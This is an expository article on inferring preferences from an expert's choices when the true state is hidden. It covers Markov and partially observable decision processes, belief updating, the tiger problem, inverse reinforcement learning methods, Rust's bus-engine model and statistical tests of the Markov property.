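# Expert preferences when the true state of the world is hidden

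## Markov states, hidden states and what an expert sees

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person, an animal or a machine values from its choices or judgements. It needs a model of how values lead to choices, and that model must account for what the chooser knew. A doctor who withholds a drug may think it harmful, or may not know that the patient has the disease it treats, and these two explanations support quite different conclusions about what the doctor values.

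Many models of decision making assume that the expert (the usual word for whoever's choices are under study, skilled or not) sees everything about the present that bears on the future. Critics answer that real experts see only partial and noisy signs of it, so preferences inferred from their choices under that assumption can be wrong. Some researchers defend the assumption as a workable simplification, while others replace it with an expert who acts on beliefs. Those who model beliefs disagree about whether an observer can take them as known, and about whether preferences concern hidden facts at all or only what people do and see. The dispute relies on a few definitions, most of them from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and control.

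### States that the expert can see

A Markov state is a description of the present that makes the past irrelevant to predicting the future, given the actions taken. In snakes and ladders, for example, someone who arrives halfway through a game and learns where the counters are and whose turn it is can forecast the result as well as someone who watched from the first roll. A photograph of a tennis ball in flight is not a Markov state, because it shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, and an earlier photograph would help. Adding the ball's speed, direction and spin makes the description Markov. The Markov property is therefore a requirement on the description rather than on the world, and if the past still helps with prediction, the description is missing something relevant.

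A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choices and rewards. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected afterwards.

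*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), uses an online shop as a running example. The state is the customer's age and gender, the contents of the cart and the customer's willingness to keep shopping. The retailer's action is to suggest a product, and the reward is the profit at checkout. In the MDP, the retailer knows the state, including the customer's willingness to keep shopping, but not how the customer will respond to a suggestion.

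An MDP allows any amount of uncertainty about what an action will do but none about the current state, and the disputed assumption is that the decision maker knows that state. Kaelbling and colleagues write that the decision maker has "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". An earlier survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the model with an imagined dialogue in which the environment opens with "You are in state 65". Textbooks still adopt the assumption, often openly as a convenience. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) assumes "for simplicity" that the state is fully observable, and adds that the same algorithms will run on partial observations but perform less well. That may be acceptable for someone building a robot, but when the model is supposed to describe a person, the assumption becomes a claim about what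 the person knew.

### Hidden states and beliefs

In a hidden Markov process, the Markov state changes over time but can be inferred only from observations. For example, a child's infection worsens or clears from one day to the next, with probabilities that depend on its current stage, but the parent sees only a thermometer reading. A high reading makes a serious infection more likely but doesn't prove it. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, describes the hidden Markov model as a Markov chain observed through noise, and notes that adding control gives a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The parent faces a POMDP when they can give medicine or call a doctor. The online retailer also faces one when privacy rules hide the customer's age and gender and it can see only the cart.

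A POMDP is an MDP with a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The state is partially observable when the observations do not determine it.

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman explain in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that even the best policy that treats the latest observation as the state can do arbitrarily badly, because two states can look the same but call for different actions. A decision maker who remembered the full history of actions and observations would lose nothing, but the number of histories grows quickly. With two actions and two observations, there are four possibilities per step and more than a million histories after ten steps.

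The way out is to carry a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed and done so far. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of s′ before the new observation. It averages the probability that the action leads to s′ from each possible previous state, weighted by the old belief in that state. The factor O(s′, a, o) then corrects the prediction by how well s′ accounts for the new observation. The denominator is the overall probability of that observation and makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

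Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot that runs into a wall stays put. The robot starts with equal belief in each of the three plain cells, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first cell, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another move east without seeing the goal, the figures are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot has learned a good deal about where it is even though it has seen only identical cells.

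A correctly computed belief contains all the information that the past provides about the present state. This idea is usually traced to the control theorist Karl Johan Åström. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) credits Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, with the result that a probability distribution over states can replace the observable history. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) names Stratonovich and Dynkin alongside him as pioneers of the early 1960s. In 1973 Smallwood and Sondik showed, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, that with finitely many decisions left the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief, which gave them an algorithm for finding it. Their example was the maintenance of a machine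 whose internal condition the operator cannot see. In the 1990s Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman brought this work into artificial intelligence, with faster algorithms and the example that most newcomers now meet first.

Åström's result also means that a POMDP is a special kind of MDP whose states are beliefs. The decision maker cannot see the world's state, but she knows her own belief and can plan from one belief to the next. The mathematics of MDPs therefore still applies when the world's state is hidden, although, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out, treating the problem this way saves no computation.

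### The tiger problem

A decision maker faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The decision maker can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and does not move the tiger. The sound comes from the tiger's door with probability 0.85 and from the other door otherwise. After a door is opened, the tiger goes behind a random door and a new round begins.

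Suppose the first sound comes from the left. The tiger stays where it is, so the prediction step changes nothing. The correction step gives "left" a weight of 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and "right" a weight of 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing each by their sum gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. A second sound from the left gives weights of 0.7225 and 0.0225, and a belief of 0.97. A third raises the belief to 0.995. A sound from the right cancels one from the left, so hearing one of each returns the belief to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other.

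If p is the belief that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100.

| Lead of left sounds over right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff from opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

After one sound, the decision maker is 85% sure where the tiger is but should still not open a door, because the tiger is much worse than the prize is good. With one decision left, listening is better than opening a door unless the decision maker is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. With two decisions left, it is never right to open a door first, however sure the decision maker is, because that would start a new round with one decision left and no information about where the tiger is.

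For the game that goes on indefinitely, with later rewards discounted, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to keep listening until one side has a lead of two and then open the other door. Waiting for a lead of three makes the opening worth 9.4 instead of 6.7, but it also delays the next round. Averaged over many rounds, waiting for a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step and waiting for a lead of three about 0.98. The best policy depends heavily on how reliable the sounds are. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability from 0.85 to 0.65, it required a lead of five.

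### The argument against assuming sight

An observer who models an expert with an MDP assumes that the expert sees the true state. Choi and Kim (2011) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* that the assumption of an omniscient agent is "often too strong in practice". An expert may be choosing as well as anyone could with limited senses, and an observer who assumes the expert sees everything will mistake the effects of ignorance for indifference or different preferences.

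In the tiger problem, for example, an expert who could see the tiger would always open the safe door at once. The best possible listener instead gives up some reward to listen about 2.7 times per round, and still opens the tiger's door in about 3% of rounds. An observer who assumes that the listener sees the tiger has to attribute both habits to the reward function or to error. The observer might wrongly conclude that the listener enjoys listening, is careless, or has little objection to meeting the tiger.

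It is hard to deny that people don't see the full state, but it is less clear how much this matters. If what people observe leaves them almost certain of the state, the two models predict almost the same choices. The objection therefore matters only when the hidden part of the state is both uncertain and important to the choice.

### Working back from choices to rewards

Planning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. This is useful because rewards generalise to new situations better than copied actions do. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example that copying an expert's actions directly can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. The same textbook describes the inverse problem as ill-posed, because many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. A reward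 of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal, and Choi and Kim note that infinitely many other rewards fit too. Methods therefore add a further criterion, such as a preference for rewards under which the expert's choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Stuart Russell's original 1998 statement of the problem, which Choi and Kim quote, lists measurements of the agent's sensory inputs among the things the observer is given, separately from the model of the environment. It therefore allowed for an expert who senses the world imperfectly. Most algorithms of the following decade used the MDP, which assumes that the expert observes the true state.

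Real experts also make mistakes, and a model that assumes the expert always takes the best action would have to reject a reward function over a single mistake. The usual remedy is softmax choice, in which the expert chooses better options more often. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the option's value and τ is a "temperature" that sets how erratic the expert is. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), for instance, fix τ at 0.3 in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Take a listener with one decision left and a belief of 0.85, for whom listening is worth −1 and opening the likelier door −6.5. At a temperature of 1 the listener opens that door about once in 250 times, and at a temperature of 5 about once in four. Softmax choice can be used whether or not the expert sees the state, since Q can be the value of an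 action in a state or of an action under a belief. But if an observer wrongly assumes that the expert sees the state, choices that come from ignorance will look like the result of a high temperature.

### Who is in the dark

Talk of a "hidden state" can refer to three different situations, depending on whether the expert, the observer or both cannot see it.

| The state is hidden from | The expert has | The observer has | Example |
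|---|---|---|---|
| The expert only | Signs of the state | The state itself | A researcher who placed the tiger watches a volunteer listen at the doors |
| The observer only | The state itself | An incomplete record | Doctors choose treatments by a blood pressure that the dataset omits |
| Both | Signs of the state | Some or all of the same signs | A parent treats a fever, and a reader later studies the parent's diary of temperatures and medicines |

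Benac and colleagues study records that leave out something the expert saw. In their blood pressure example, Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, Treatment B is best for everyone else, and every doctor prescribes accordingly. If nobody recorded the blood pressure, a researcher using conventional inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors err a quarter of the time. In a footnote, Benac and colleagues distinguish this from partial observability, a term they use only for cases in which neither the decision maker nor the researcher sees the whole state.

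The objection to the MDP applies only when the expert cannot see the true state. The doctors in the example do see it, so an MDP describes them correctly and the fault lies in the data. In both cases a competent expert appears to blunder, but the remedies differ. Recording blood pressure would fix the doctors' dataset. To model the listener in the tiger example, an observer needs a record of the sounds and some account of how the listener turned them into a belief. Recording the tiger's actual location would not help, and might mislead the observer into thinking that the listener knew it.

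## The view that the expert can be treated as seeing the state

People who model an expert with an MDP argue that the state is part of the model, so they can choose one that the expert sees, or one close enough for the purpose. Few of them believe that the expert sees everything. Some use the whole history as the state, and others use a summary of it. Many economists also assume that the expert sees more than the observer does. Statisticians have added a way to check from data whether a proposed state is good enough.

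### The history as the state

Any process becomes Markov if the state is everything that has happened so far. Write hₜ for the history of actions and observations up to time t. After the next action aₜ and observation oₜ₊₁, the new history is hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁), and

Pr(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, hₜ₋₁, …, h₀) = Pr(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

because hₜ already contains every earlier history. Nothing in the argument depends on what the process is.

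Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, states the modeller's position: "All properly modeled problems are Markovian." He also claims that all models of real applications are possibly non-Markovian. He defines the state broadly. His earlier paper, *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019), includes the physical state, other information and beliefs about whatever the decision maker cannot observe. On that definition, a POMDP is properly modelled once its state includes beliefs, so Powell's first claim does not justify leaving them out.

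Research on programs that learn to play video games uses the same argument. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network on seven Atari games using only the screen and the score. Because one screen is not enough to determine what is happening in the game, they defined the state as the full sequence of screens and actions, which produced a very large but finite MDP.

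The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Suppose a person with diabetes chooses each hour among four doses of insulin, and a glucose meter shows one of five levels. That gives 4 × 5 = 20 possibilities an hour, 160,000 after four hours and about 1.7 × 10³¹ after a day. Six patients followed hourly for eight weeks would supply about 8,000 records, so most of the possible four-hour histories would never appear in the data. An observer trying to learn from repeated choices in the same state would almost never see the same state twice. Mnih and colleagues call learning a separate value for each sequence "totally impractical", and Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes the full sequence as "purely a theoretical construct".

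There is also a difficulty that more data would not remove. In the tiger problem, taking the history as the state makes the state a string of sounds, which the listener certainly knows. But the reward for opening the right-hand door after two sounds from the left is then 6.7, the expected payoff at that point. That number mixes the listener's dislike of tigers with her confidence about where this one is. The history rescues the mathematics of the MDP, but the rewards it yields are no longer a clean record of what the expert values. (Some researchers think that preferences belong to histories anyway, which is a separate view.)

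### Windows and summaries

In practice nobody needs the whole history if a small part of it does the same work. The standard example is the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. Like the photograph of the tennis ball, a single frame hides the direction of travel. If the ball is at position 43, it may be on its way to 46 or back to 40. If it was at 40 one frame earlier, it is moving three units per frame and will next be at 46. As long as the ball flies straight at a steady speed,

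xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁

so two successive positions make a Markov state where one does not.

Frame stacking applies this idea to whole screens. Mnih and colleagues fed their network the last four frames at once, and it beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, point out that the true state of an Atari game is the console's 128 bytes of memory, which no player sees. They searched the 49 games in a later study by Mnih's group and found none that remained partially observable given four frames. Since people see motion as readily as position, it therefore seems harmless for an observer watching someone play Pong to assume that the player sees the state.

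The alternative to a window is a recurrent memory. The network keeps a fixed number of values m and updates them at each step from their old values and the new observation, mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ). Training adjusts f so that m retains whatever helps with the task. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the size of such a model does not grow with the length of the history. In the tiger problem, the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds is a perfect summary of this kind.

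Hausknecht and Stone compared the two methods by replacing one layer of the Atari network with a recurrent layer, so that the network received a single frame at a time. The recurrent network played well even on a version of Pong in which the screen randomly went blank half the time, and some of its units responded to events that no single frame could show, such as a missed ball. On nine ordinary games it did about as well overall as the network with stacked frames, though it scored far higher on Frostbite (2,875 against 519) and far lower on Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). When they trained both networks on normal screens and tested them on flickering ones, both got worse, but the recurrent network's performance dropped less.

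Windows work when the relevant past is recent, an assumption that *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) calls "not always realistic". In the tiger example, if the only sound so far came from the left, the next will come from the left with probability 0.745. If two sounds from the right preceded it, that probability is 0.255. A window of one sound is identical in both cases. Longer windows also leave out earlier sounds that affect the prediction, although the loss shrinks as the window grows. Even for Atari, the matter is less settled than Hausknecht and Stone suggest. Castro varied how many frames a standard network stacked and skipped in five games, and the scores changed a great deal. He concludes that Atari is better described as a POMDP, with stacking as one way to handle the partial observability.

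Summaries can also break the Markov property when they merge states that look equivalent. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which, after merging two states, one has to know the previous action to predict what the next one will do.

For someone inferring preferences, the more serious objection is that a summary can predict well and still omit what the expert cares about. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose summary should keep the positions and speeds of other vehicles but can drop the colour of buildings and the type of roadside trees, which are irrelevant to navigation. That is sensible when the car's task is known, but human drivers may care about more than navigation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement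 Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, in which travellers traded off scenery, among other things, against distance and traffic. An observer whose summary had dropped the trees would have to treat a scenic detour as a mistake. The observer cannot tell which details are safe to drop without already knowing roughly what the expert values, which is what the observer set out to learn.

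### Experts who see more than the observer

Economists who study choices over time mostly assume that the expert sees the state and the observer sees only part of it. This model goes back to John Rust, who used it in 1987 to study bus engine replacement. Rawat and Rust describe it in a survey that compares it with inverse reinforcement learning.

It starts from the difficulty that softmax choice usually serves to fix. Except when two actions tie, the best policy in an MDP never varies within a state, whereas real people in the same recorded state do different things. Rust's answer was to add to the state something that only the expert sees:

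1. The full state is a pair (s, ε). Everyone sees s. Only the expert sees ε, a list of "shocks" with one number for each action.
2. The reward for action a is r(s, a) + ε(a), so a shock makes an action a little more or less attractive on that occasion.
3. The next shocks do not depend on the current ones. They are drawn afresh at each step, given the new s.
4. The expert takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where Q is the action's value without the current shock.
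5. The observer, who sees only s, works out how often each action would come out on top.

Suppose a commuter values the bus at 3 and cycling at 2. She takes the bus on most mornings. When the sun is out and she has time to spare, the shock in favour of cycling exceeds the shock in favour of the bus by more than 1, and she cycles. She never chooses at random or makes an error, but an observer who doesn't know the weather or her schedule sees only that she sometimes takes the bus and sometimes cycles.

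The softmax rule comes from a particular assumption about the shocks, which is that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks of scale σ follows a logistic curve. The probability that the commuter takes the bus is therefore

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(3 − 2)/σ)) = exp(3/σ) ÷ (exp(3/σ) + exp(2/σ))

or 73% when σ is 1. With more than two actions, the same assumption gives the general softmax rule, with σ as the temperature. The distribution also gives a simple formula for the value of being in a state before the shocks arrive, σ log Σ exp(Q/σ). For the commuter this comes to 3.31, a little more than the bus is worth, because she gains from being able to cycle on the good days.

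So a rule that many researchers introduced to allow for mistakes also describes an expert who makes none. Rawat and Rust show that the rule also fits a third explanation, common in machine learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for behaving unpredictably, though they doubt that people value unpredictability. The three explanations give identical choice probabilities, but a high temperature means something different in each. Rust's is the only one in which it reflects good reasons that the observer cannot see.

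This is a strong defence in cases like the doctors who prescribe by a blood pressure that nobody recorded. Its weak point is the third step, because blood pressure persists from one visit to the next while the shocks are drawn afresh each time. Suppose each patient comes twice and a quarter have low blood pressure on both occasions. These patients get Treatment A twice, and the rest get Treatment B twice. A model with independent shocks can match the overall share of A, but it predicts that only one patient in 16 will get A at both visits and that three in eight will switch, when in fact nobody switches. The observer could repair the fit by adding the previous treatment to the state, but would then conclude that doctors dislike changing treatments, when they are only reading the same blood pressure again.

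The independence assumption fits even less well when the expert cannot see the state either. The listener at the doors has a private belief built up from past sounds, so today's sound still matters to her tomorrow. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say it was made for computational reasons. They cite methods that allow persistent shocks but require a lot of computation, and others that simulate the missing variables. Such methods can handle a lasting condition that the expert sees and the observer does not, but they do not by themselves describe an expert who has to work out what that condition is.

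### Testing the Markov property

Whether a record is Markov is partly an empirical question. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, devised a test for it, which they describe as the first valid one for sequential decisions. If the current measurements and action, together called Xₜ, make the past irrelevant, then whatever Xₜ fails to predict about the next measurements Oₜ₊₁ should be unrelated to whatever it fails to reveal about the previous step. In symbols, for any functions g and h, the average of

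[g(Oₜ₊₁) − E(g(Oₜ₊₁) | Xₜ)] × [h(Xₜ₋₁) − E(h(Xₜ₋₁) | Xₜ)]

should be zero. Shi and colleagues trained one model to predict forwards and another to predict backwards, and multiplied their errors. The average stays at zero if either model is right, which protects the test from flaws in the other. They repeated the calculation for 100 random pairs of functions and several gaps in time, and rejected the Markov property if the largest average was too big to be chance. When the test rejects, the analyst adds another step of the past to the state and tries again. If it still rejects with a long window, the process is probably a POMDP.

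They applied the test to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state was each hour's average blood glucose, carbohydrate intake and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. They also used the data to learn a dosing policy for each window length, training on three patients and estimating each policy's value on the other three. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, later ran a newer test by Zhou and colleagues on the same data.

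| Hours in the state | p-value, 2020 test | p-value, newer test | Estimated value of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.240 | −52.57 |

A small p-value is evidence against the Markov property. Shi and colleagues rejected windows of up to three hours and chose four, which also gave the best policy of the ten lengths they tried. The evidence against a one-hour window is overwhelming, and moving to two hours brings most of the gain, but the case for exactly four is much weaker. Shi considers the newer test more reliable because the older one sometimes rejects too often. At the original study's strict 0.01 threshold, the newer test would have led them to choose a window of three hours or less.

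Ye, Zhu and Zhu (2024), in *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process*, used a different method on a 12-patient version of the data and found that two hours were enough. They argue that testing one window after another lets errors accumulate. In one of their simulations, the right answer was two steps, but the 2020 procedure chose four in 99% of runs when there were six measurements per step. With three measurements per step, as in the diabetes data, it was right in 99% of runs.

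All the analyses agree that a few hours of history are enough for the data to pass, which supports using a window. But the test examines only the recorded data, so a failure does not show that the expert lacked information. The doctors' dataset could fail only because nobody wrote down the blood pressure, even if the doctors knew it. The test also assumes that the decision maker acts on the recorded state alone, which would be wrong for a patient who feels shaky and takes less insulin.

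Passing the test also does not show that the expert saw the state. Shi and colleagues tried their test on a simulated tiger problem in which the listener heard 20 sounds, each indicating the tiger's location correctly 70% of the time, and then opened a door at random. With only the sounds on record, the test usually rejected the data as an MDP, though less often with longer windows. When they added the tiger's true location to the record, rejections fell to about the rate expected by chance, even though the listener had never seen the tiger.

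## The view that experts act on beliefs about a hidden state

Researchers who hold this view keep the MDP's reward function but change their assumption about what the expert knows. Rewards still depend on the true state of the world, such as the tiger's location, but the expert weighs them by her belief about that state and takes the action with the highest expected value. They also assume that she knows how reliable her observations are and applies Bayes' rule without error.

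This view separates the expert's beliefs from her rewards, which are combined in a single payoff when the history serves as the state. The payoff of 6.7 after two sounds from the left comes from a belief of 0.97 and rewards of 10 and −100. If someone muffled the sounds, the listener's beliefs would change but her rewards would not, and an observer who had learned the rewards could work out what she would do next. The belief is still the usual starting point for control under partial observability. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026), for example, calls it the "natural state variable for control" when the state is hidden.

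### Planning from beliefs

The Bellman equation describes the best that such an expert can do:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

V(b) is the most reward she can expect from belief b onwards. The first sum is the expected immediate reward of action a, averaged over the hidden states according to her belief in each. The second sum covers future rewards. Each observation o follows the action with probability Pr(o | a, b), the denominator in Bayes' rule, and leaves her with the new belief b′. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and "max" picks the action with the highest total.

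In the tiger problem with γ = 0.75, the value Choi and Kim use, the listener's position is worth 1.93 before she hears any sound and 8.13 when she has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. After one sound from the left, the next will come from the left with probability 0.745, giving her that lead of two, and otherwise will return her to the start. Listening again is therefore worth −1 + 0.75 × (0.745 × 8.13 + 0.255 × 1.93) = 3.91. Opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5 + 0.75 × 1.93 = −5.05, so she should listen again. She dislikes listening in itself and chooses it only for what she may learn.

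### Rewards from a known policy

Choi and Kim inferred rewards from behaviour in two situations. In the simpler one, the observer has the expert's whole policy in the form of a finite-state controller, a kind of flowchart in which each node has an action and an arrow for each possible observation leads to the next node. The tiger listener needs five nodes: one for no lead, two for a lead of one on either side, and two for a lead of two. Having the full policy can be realistic. For instance, engineers who build telephone dialogue systems may write the system's policy by hand without ever stating the rewards behind it.

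For a given controller, the value of being at node n when the hidden state is s is

V(n, s) = R(s, aₙ) + γ Σ T(s, aₙ, s′) O(s′, aₙ, o) V(nₒ, s′)

where aₙ is the node's action, nₒ is the node that follows observation o, and the sum runs over next states and observations. Choi and Kim assume that the observer knows everything here except R. The value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and "the expert's policy is at least as good as this other one" becomes a linear inequality. Suppose the listener has one decision left and a belief of 0.85, and she chooses to listen. If L, G and F are the rewards for listening, for the safe door and for the tiger's door, her choice implies that

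L ≥ 0.85G + 0.15F

The true rewards satisfy this, since −1 is more than −6.5, but so do rewards of zero. Choi and Kim therefore use linear programming to find the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities and make the expert's policy beat the alternatives by the largest total margin. They subtract a penalty for the total size of the rewards, which pushes many rewards to zero.

It is hard to decide which alternative policies to compare with the expert's. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies. For example, if the listener could see the tiger, she would have two states, three actions and nine policies. The observer need only check that changing the action in one state for one step never does better than the expert's policy. A POMDP has infinitely many policies, because a controller can have any number of nodes. The expert's policy must also be at least as good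 as the alternatives at every belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs.

Choi and Kim check only the beliefs that the expert actually reaches, and they offer three ways of generating a finite set of alternatives:

- One-step deviations change the action at one node, and where each observation leads from it, for a single step. The altered policy then goes back to following the expert's.
- Policy improvement builds every possible new node, each with an action and a set of arrows into the existing controller. By a theorem of Ronald Howard's that Eric Hansen extended to controllers, a policy that is not optimal must gain from some such node at some belief.
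- The witness theorem, from Kaelbling and colleagues, shows that if a useful new node is missing, redirecting a single arrow is enough to reveal it. The observer can therefore change one arrow at a time, except for actions that the expert never takes, which still need the full set.

With N nodes, A actions and Z observations, these produce very different numbers of alternatives.

| Method | General number | Two nodes, two actions, two observations | Heaven/Hell maze |
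|---|---|---|---|
| One-step deviations | N × A × Nᶻ | 16 | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Policy improvement | A × Nᶻ | 8 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Witness theorem | At most N² × Z if the expert uses every action | 4 | 3,260 |

Heaven/Hell, one of the test problems described below, has 11 observations, and the expert's controller has 18 nodes. Because of this size, only the witness method could solve it, and it took about six seconds. With a suitable penalty, all three methods found the same rewards on the problems they could solve.

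The inequalities are necessary but not sufficient for the expert's policy to be optimal under the learned rewards. They do not cover beliefs that the expert never reaches. They also omit what she would do in situations that never arise, because her controller has no nodes for those situations.

### When closer numbers give worse choices

Choi and Kim use the tiger problem to show why a learned reward function cannot be judged by how far its numbers are from the true ones.

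| Rewards | Listening | Safe door | Tiger's door | Distance from true rewards | True value of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Smaller prize | −1 | 5.68 | −100 | 6.10 | 1.93 |
| Enjoyable listening | 3.05 | 10 | −100 | 5.73 | 1.02 |

The distance between a reward function and the true one is the square root of the summed squared differences over every state and action. Cutting the prize almost in half leaves the best policy unchanged. Giving listening a positive reward produces a reward function that is closer to the true one than the function with the smaller prize, but its best policy earns only about half as much.

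The "smaller prize" rewards are those Choi and Kim's method learned, after an adjustment (reward shaping) that does not change which policy is best. They therefore scored their methods by how much the resulting policy earned under the true rewards. This is the right test for someone who wants a machine to copy the expert's competence, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what the expert values, because an observer who thinks the prize is worth 5.68 would get full marks.

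### Five test problems

Choi and Kim tested the methods on standard problems, using a computed policy as the expert. Besides the tiger and the four-cell corridor, they used a five-by-five grid in which the expert senses only adjacent walls. In Heaven/Hell, the expert must visit a priest to learn which of two places is heaven. In Rock Sample, a rover with a noisy sensor must find out which of three rocks are worth sampling. The table gives the true value of the policy that each learned reward function produced.

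| Problem | Expert | Learned from the expert's policy | Learned from recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Corridor | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Grid | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Heaven/Hell | 8.64 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Rock Sample | 21.11 | 7.69 | 19.05 |

When the method learned from the expert's policy on Rock Sample, the resulting policy earned 13.42 less than the expert's 21.11. The expert's policy was optimal under the learned rewards, as the constraints required, but another policy did equally well under those rewards and much worse under the true ones. Choi and Kim blame the method's preference for wide margins and small rewards, which led it to choose the wrong reward function from the many that satisfied the constraints.

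A learned reward function can achieve a perfect score and still describe the expert's preferences poorly. In Heaven/Hell, the true rewards are +1 for heaven and −1 for hell. The learned function instead gives +1 for particular moves that trace the expert's trip to the priest and then to heaven. Both functions lead to equally good behaviour in this maze, but they could lead to different behaviour if the priest moved.

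The last column comes from Choi and Kim's other situation, in which the observer has only records of what the expert saw and did. It works as follows:

1. The observer uses Bayes' rule to reconstruct the expert's belief at each step.
2. The observer writes the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, such as whether the rover is sampling a good rock, and guesses the weights.
3. A computer finds the best policy for that guess.
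4. The observer adjusts the weights so that the expert does better than every policy found so far, and repeats the process until the expert's lead almost disappears.

Choi and Kim tried three versions with 2,000 recorded runs. Two compare how often the expert and the candidate policies encounter each feature, and the table reports one of these. The third compares the values of the policies, and it was less reliable because very different weights can produce almost the same value. On Rock Sample with 1,024 features, one for each combination of state and action, the third version produced a policy worth −26.42. When Choi and Kim specified in advance which combinations shared a reward, it produced one worth 20.84. Part of its success therefore depended on prior information about what might matter to the expert.

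### A manager who cannot see the engine

Choi and Kim assume that the observer knows in advance how the hidden state changes and how it produces observations. Other researchers have relaxed this assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a method for an observer who does not know how likely each observation is in each state. In *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Chang, Garcia and colleagues estimate both the rewards and the hidden process from recorded observations and choices.

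Their example uses data from *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). Rust obtained the records from Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. They cover 162 buses between December 1974 and May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a repair diary. Each month Zurcher either carried out ordinary maintenance on a bus or replaced its engine. *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Modeling* (2022) notes that economists still use the problem as a benchmark for new methods.

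Rust modelled Zurcher's choices as depending on the mileage since the last engine replacement and on private shocks. He recognised that the odometer "might be only one indicator of the physical state of the bus". Chang and colleagues add that physical state to the model as an engine that is either good or bad, and neither Zurcher nor the modeller can see which. Both see the mileage, which affects maintenance costs and also gives evidence about the engine's state, because buses with good and bad engines tend to cover different distances in a month. A replacement engine is always good.

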